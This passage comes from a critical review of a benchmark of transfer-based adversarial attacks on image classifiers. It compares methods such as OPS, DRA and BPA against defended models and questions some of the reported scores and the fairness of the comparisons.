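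Wang and colleagues do not report MI-FGSM with ViT as the surrogate, so their table can rank these refinements but not show how much any of them improves transfer. Comparing them with MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate would mix the effect of refinement with that of changing the model.

### OPS and the other input transformations

The attack with the highest average in the benchmark is an input transformation called Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS). It combines random transformations of the image with random noise around it. In the notation of the earlier sections, each step seeks to raise the average of

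J(f(T(x′ + ξ)), y)

over many random transformations T and many random perturbations ξ. Like Lin and colleagues, OPS's developers treat each T as part of the surrogate and not of the image. The noise ξ adds the sampling of nearby points that PGN and similar attacks use.

The next table compares OPS with DIM, the original random resizing method, and with Learn to Transform (L2T), which learns a suitable series of transformations as the attack runs. Apart from OPS, L2T had the highest average of any input transformation.

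| Target | DIM (%) | L2T (%) | OPS (%) | BPA (%) | DRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven undefended networks | 50.9 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 72.6 | 88.2 |
| HGD | 42.0 | 85.5 | 98.1 | 76.3 | 93.2 |
| NRP | 58.3 | 80.2 | 92.5 | 76.9 | 86.4 |
| DiffPure | 19.9 | 42.1 | 88.9 | 29.4 | 75.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 28.8 | 39.6 | 69.4 | 33.2 | 85.7 |
| Adversarial training | 41.4 | 48.6 | 60.9 | 43.9 | 70.8 |

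OPS does better than DRA against undefended networks, HGD, NRP and DiffPure, but DRA does better by 10 points against adversarial training and by 16 against randomized smoothing. If the clean error rates assumed earlier are right, OPS made the adversarially trained classifier misclassify about 37% of the inputs it would otherwise have classified correctly, and DRA about 53%.

OPS's result on adversarial training is still surprising, because in earlier sections attacks from ordinary surrogates barely affected robust classifiers. OPS gained 20 points over MI-FGSM, twice AWT's gain, without changing the surrogate's weights. Its random noise may be the reason. If the noise hides fine patterns during the attack, the averaged gradients will favour patterns that survive noise, and those should also survive DiffPure and randomized smoothing. Robust classifiers are also insensitive to most fine patterns.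 Running OPS without the noise would test this explanation.

These attacks need very different amounts of computation, which makes some of the comparisons unfair. BPA and DRA need one gradient per step once the surrogate is ready. OPS averages over both transformations and noise, so ten of each would mean 100 gradients. Wang and colleagues do not report how much computation each attack used. The Diversity Ensemble Method shows how much averaging alone can help. It averages several DIM copies at different sizes, which raised the average over all 13 models from 49.6% to 68.1%.

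DIM and BPA both use a single gradient per step, so comparing them avoids this problem. BPA did better on all six rows, by 22 points on undefended networks and 34 against HGD, but by only 2.5 against adversarial training. A good refinement therefore beats the simplest input transformation when both use the same number of gradients per step, but neither is very effective against a robust classifier.

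Wang and colleagues warn against directly comparing attacks from different families, because an attacker can combine them. The warning applies to any conclusion that OPS makes refinement unnecessary. DRA scores higher than OPS on the two most resistant targets, which suggests that refining the surrogate provides a benefit that OPS does not.

### Targeted attacks on defended models

Wang and colleagues also tested 25 targeted attacks with 300 steps. Excluding OPS, almost all failed completely against four of the five defences. The highest score was 0.3% against adversarial training, 0.4% against randomized smoothing and 2.9% against DiffPure. Against NRP, one ensemble attack reached 18.1% and no other exceeded 3.5%.

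HGD was again the exception. The table shows four of the strongest attacks, followed by OPS. M3D trains a generator against two classifiers and keeps their disagreement small. Everywhere Attack adds features of the target class to many parts of the image. SASD-WS refines the surrogate by training it on its own predictions while flattening its loss landscape.

| Attack | Seven undefended networks (%) | HGD (%) | NRP (%) | DiffPure (%) | Randomized smoothing (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
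|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | 77.6 | 86.8 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| M3D | 61.9 | 80.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| SASD-WS | 54.2 | 76.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Everywhere Attack | 54.0 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| OPS | 23.7 | 70.0 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 36.3 | 45.2 |

These scores need no correction for clean errors, and they make the untargeted results look less alarming for some uses. Under L2T, the adversarially trained classifier mislabelled up to 48.6% of images, including those it got wrong without an attack, but it gave the attacker's chosen label on only two images in 1,000.

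The OPS results are hard to believe. On undefended networks, which are easier to attack, OPS produced the chosen label for 23.7% of images, far fewer than L2T. On the adversarially trained classifier, one of the hardest targets, it apparently did so for 45.2%, while no other attack exceeded 0.3%.

More likely, the five defended scores count any wrong label, as in the untargeted tests. All five lie between the scores of weak untargeted attacks and OPS's untargeted scores. Against adversarial training, for instance, 45.2% falls between the weakest attack's 38.4% and OPS's 60.9%. Against randomized smoothing, 36.3% falls between 26.2% and 69.4%. Until someone repeats the test, these figures are not good evidence that OPS can make a defended model output a chosen label.

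Wang and colleagues also did not run DRA, BPA or any other method from their "model-related" group as a targeted attack. DRA is the most important omission, because it had some targeted success against a lightly trained robust network in its developers' tests. Of the targeted methods in the benchmark, SASD-WS is the closest to surrogate refinement, but its near-zero scores on four defences do not show how well DRA would perform.

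### Averages, ensembles and missing combinations

The benchmark's overall averages include ResNet-50 even when it is the surrogate, which favours attacks that keep the surrogate unchanged. For example, linear backpropagation (LinBP) fooled ResNet-50 on every image and had an average success rate of 46.6% over all 13 models. The Meta-Transfer Attack (MTA), which trains a separate surrogate, fooled ResNet-50 on 68.7% of images and averaged 47.0%. Without ResNet-50, the averages are 42.1% for LinBP and 45.2% for MTA, so MTA's lead grows from 0.4 to about 3 percentage points.

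The table of ensemble attacks has a similar problem. According to its caption, all the methods used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together as surrogates. Ghost Networks and LGV normally derive their variants from a single network, and they appear, from their scores, to have done so here. Ghost Networks fooled ResNet-50 on 99.3% of images but Inception v3 on only 51.6%, whereas the basic four-network attack fooled all four on more than 99%. Ranking Ghost Networks and LGV against attacks that had three more surrogates would be unfair.

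LGV's developers tested it only on undefended targets. If LGV did use ResNet-50 alone in the benchmark, its results there provide the missing comparison against defences. LGV gained 40 points over MI-FGSM against HGD, but only 4.0 against adversarial training and 4.7 against DiffPure. This pattern is much like that of BPA and model alignment.

The ensemble results also cast doubt on the NRP scores. Adding the three other surrogates raised the success rate against NRP from 58.5% to 93.8%, higher than against any other defence. The classifier behind the purifier may therefore be one of the four surrogates, in which case the attacker already had its weights.

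Wang and colleagues left out combinations of methods from different families, although they encourage researchers to study them. An earlier benchmark of more than 30 attacks, *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), looked for useful combinations of input transformations and optimisers. A similar test for refinement would run DRA and OPS separately and together on the adversarially trained classifier, where both could still improve, and would use the same number of gradients per step for OPS with and without DRA.
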